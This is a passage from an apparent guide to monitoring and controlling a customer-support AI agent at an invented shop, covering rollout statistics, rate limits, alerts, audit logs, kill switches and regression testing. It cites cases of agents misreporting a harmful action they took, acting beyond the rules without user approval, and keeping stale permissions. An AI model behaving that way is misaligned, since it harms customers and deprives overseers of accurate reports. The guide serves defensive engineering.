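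A trial on 1% of chats that starts without problems is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If the shop has 10,000 chats a day, the trial would include about 100 of them. An agent that made a wrong change in one chat out of 1,000 would still have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of making none on the first day. The shop would need about 30 days without a wrong change to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and only if it noticed every wrong change. The early stages test resistance to attack much less well than ordinary service, because if 10 attackers a day contact the shop, only one every ten days on average would reach the trial.

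DoorDash, a food delivery company, used to test support chatbot changes by releasing them to about 1% of users and having people read the transcripts. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how the company now simulates customers before release. In one comparison, the simulation produced 302 conversations in five minutes, and 46% ended with a request for a human or a transfer to one. Live traffic produced 175 conversations in seven hours, and 44% ended that way. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by up to about 11 percentage points. Similar rates for a common outcome also don't show that the simulation would reveal a rare account takeover.

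DoorDash's simulation replaces the refund service and other tools with stand-ins, so it can test fraud cases without paying out money. But it can't find a fault in the real service, like the one behind Instagram's reset tool.

### Limits and alerts

A limit on changes per hour reduces the damage when every other layer has failed. If customers of the invented shop make four genuine e-mail changes an hour on average, at random times, they would exceed a limit of 12 an hour in only two or three hours a year. In reality, requests come in bursts, for example when an internet provider closes its e-mail service, so the shop queues extra requests for staff instead of refusing them. The limit would not catch a thief who takes over one account an hour. An attacker could also flood the queue to delay honest customers, so the shop also limits requests per account.

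Some events should never happen, so a single case should trigger an alert. At the invented shop, these include a login reset sent to an address that isn't on file, an e-mail change without a fresh login, and any change the agent makes without a matching gate decision. Just counting the reset links might have alerted Meta weeks earlier.

Other alerts compare activity with what is normal for the shop. The shop looks for several accounts switching to the same new e-mail address, a jump in refunds, or more customers disputing changes. It also investigates when the gate's denials suddenly fall to zero, which could mean either a day without problems or a broken gate. None of these patterns proves fraud, since a family may share an address and a faulty batch of lamps can increase refunds.

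The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking agents' reports against system logs and using several independent monitoring systems. At the shop, software compares what the agent told the customer with what changed in the records. This comparison would catch the agents in DTap that carried out a harmful call and then said they couldn't help. The agencies also advise prioritizing cases where a guardrail was triggered or a human refused an action. These cases are a sensible place to start, but the shop also has to review a random sample of approved changes, because a rule missing from the gate produces no denials.

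Because overloaded reviewers may approve everything, Millstone and colleagues suggest treating a rising number of held calls as a reason to review the policy.

### Logs that record the evidence

A log entry containing only "agent changed e-mail address" doesn't show whether the change was right. The joint guidance describes a fictional company where an attacker misuses an agent that can approve payments. The log looks legitimate because every action appears under the trusted agent's name, which delays detection.

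For each proposed change, the invented shop records the following:

- the session identity, and how and when the customer logged in
- the exact call, including every value
- the facts the gate read from the records, such as the delivery date
- the result of each rule, and the version of the rules
- the customer's or employee's approval, if the change needed one
- the model that answered, the version of its instructions, and whether the change went through

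With this entry, an employee can see why the gate allowed a refund even if the delivery date has since changed. The log can also include the agent's explanation, but only as a claim to check. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a human review any request to delete them. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the agent could remove the evidence.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they collect addresses, orders and conversations in one place. Millstone and colleagues recommend logging as little as possible and deleting it soon. The shop never logs passwords or one-time codes, and it deletes most chat text sooner than the record of the account change. It can't delete everything quickly because a customer may not notice an account takeover for months.

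### Switching off one write tool

If the invented shop finds that e-mail changes are going wrong, it needs to stop them without shutting down order tracking and cancellations. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended having a way to interrupt or halt an agent, among other controls. A separate switch for each write tool is more useful than one for the whole agent, because staff will hesitate less to use it.

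The switch that disables a tool has to work in the service that changes the records, because the model may ignore an instruction and software may still run a tool that is hidden from the model. The service also has to check the switch before every call, because a cached permission could keep a disabled tool running. A similar failure occurs in another fictional case from the guidance, where a support agent keeps using permissions it received at start-up, so an attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

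When staff switch off e-mail changes, the software also has to stop changes already in progress by cancelling unused approvals, holding changes that are still in a waiting period, and cancelling login reset links sent to recently changed addresses. An alert for an event that should never happen can trigger the switch automatically, which matters most at night. A false alarm would then leave some honest customers unable to change their e-mail address until morning, but that usually does less harm than leaving a faulty tool on. The shop practises using the switch on its test system to find any faults before an emergency.

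### Helping the customers affected

Disabling a tool doesn't undo changes it has already made. Suppose a fault in the gate let 60 e-mail changes through without a fresh login, and most of them were probably genuine. Restoring the old addresses would lock out customers who no longer have those inboxes, while leaving the new ones would help any thieves. The shop freezes purchases and account changes on all 60 accounts, sends a warning to every address and phone number it held for them before the fault, and asks each owner to log in with a passkey or go through account recovery. It stops any parcels it can, refunds fraudulent purchases, and extends refund deadlines that passed during the freeze.

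An agent can harm people who never used it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal. A company therefore has to search for everything the agent changed, not just contact the people who chatted with it. It also needs staff who can make corrections the agent can't, and a way for affected people to reach those staff without logging in.

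### When to test again

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends rerunning tests after every change and adding new cases from live use. OpenAI also reports that Intercom, which sells a support agent, tests every new OpenAI model on past support conversations and in live comparisons before deploying it. For the invented shop, the tests needed depend on what has changed.

| What changes | What may go wrong | What to test again |
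|---|---|---|
| Model | It gives in to different arguments or uses tools differently | The full test set, old attacks and a new red-team test |
| Instructions | Wording that fixes one rule weakens another | All conversation tests, including honest requests |
| Tool or the service behind it | A new value or route escapes the gate | Borderline cases, through to the real service's test copy |
| Policy | The gate, instructions and judge follow different versions | New cases for the changed rule, and old cases with corrected answers |

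If the shop extends its refund limit from 30 to 45 days but forgets to update the agent's instructions, the agent may refuse a customer on day 40. The gate would have allowed the refund, but the agent never sends it the request. The shop can find this error only by testing the whole conversation.

A model can also change without the company's knowledge. For one of his judges, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. The shop should check that field on every call and run a small set of tests each day, even when its own developers have changed nothing.

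### Turning an incident into a permanent test

*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DoorDash finds and fixes chatbot failures. People first read conversations to find a problem. The team then writes a check for that failure, compares a model judge's verdicts with human ones, and builds test cases from the failed conversations. Developers change the chatbot until enough cases pass, then run the full set of more than 50 checks to see whether anything else got worse. After a live comparison with the old version, the team continues to run the same checks on real conversations. DoorDash reports that this process cut invented statements in simulations by 90% and that the improvement carried over to live use, though it gives no live figure.

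OpenAI describes a similar practice for its own support agent, which handles refunds. Support staff flag good and bad conversations, which become tests that run continuously while the agent is in use.

Suppose the invented shop's agent refunded a lamp twice because the connection failed after the first refund and the agent tried again. The shop recreates the order and the failed connection on its test system, with the customer's personal details removed. The test passes only if the agent issues exactly one refund. Before fixing anything, the developers confirm that the test fails, because a test that passes on the faulty version hasn't reproduced the problem.

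They then add a similar case that should succeed, in which a customer returns two identical lamps and is owed two refunds. Without it, a fix that blocks any second refund would appear to work. They keep both cases in the test set after the fix and rerun them whenever the model, instructions, refund tool or policy changes. If the shop later replaces its payment provider, the same fault could return in software that nobody has connected with the old incident.
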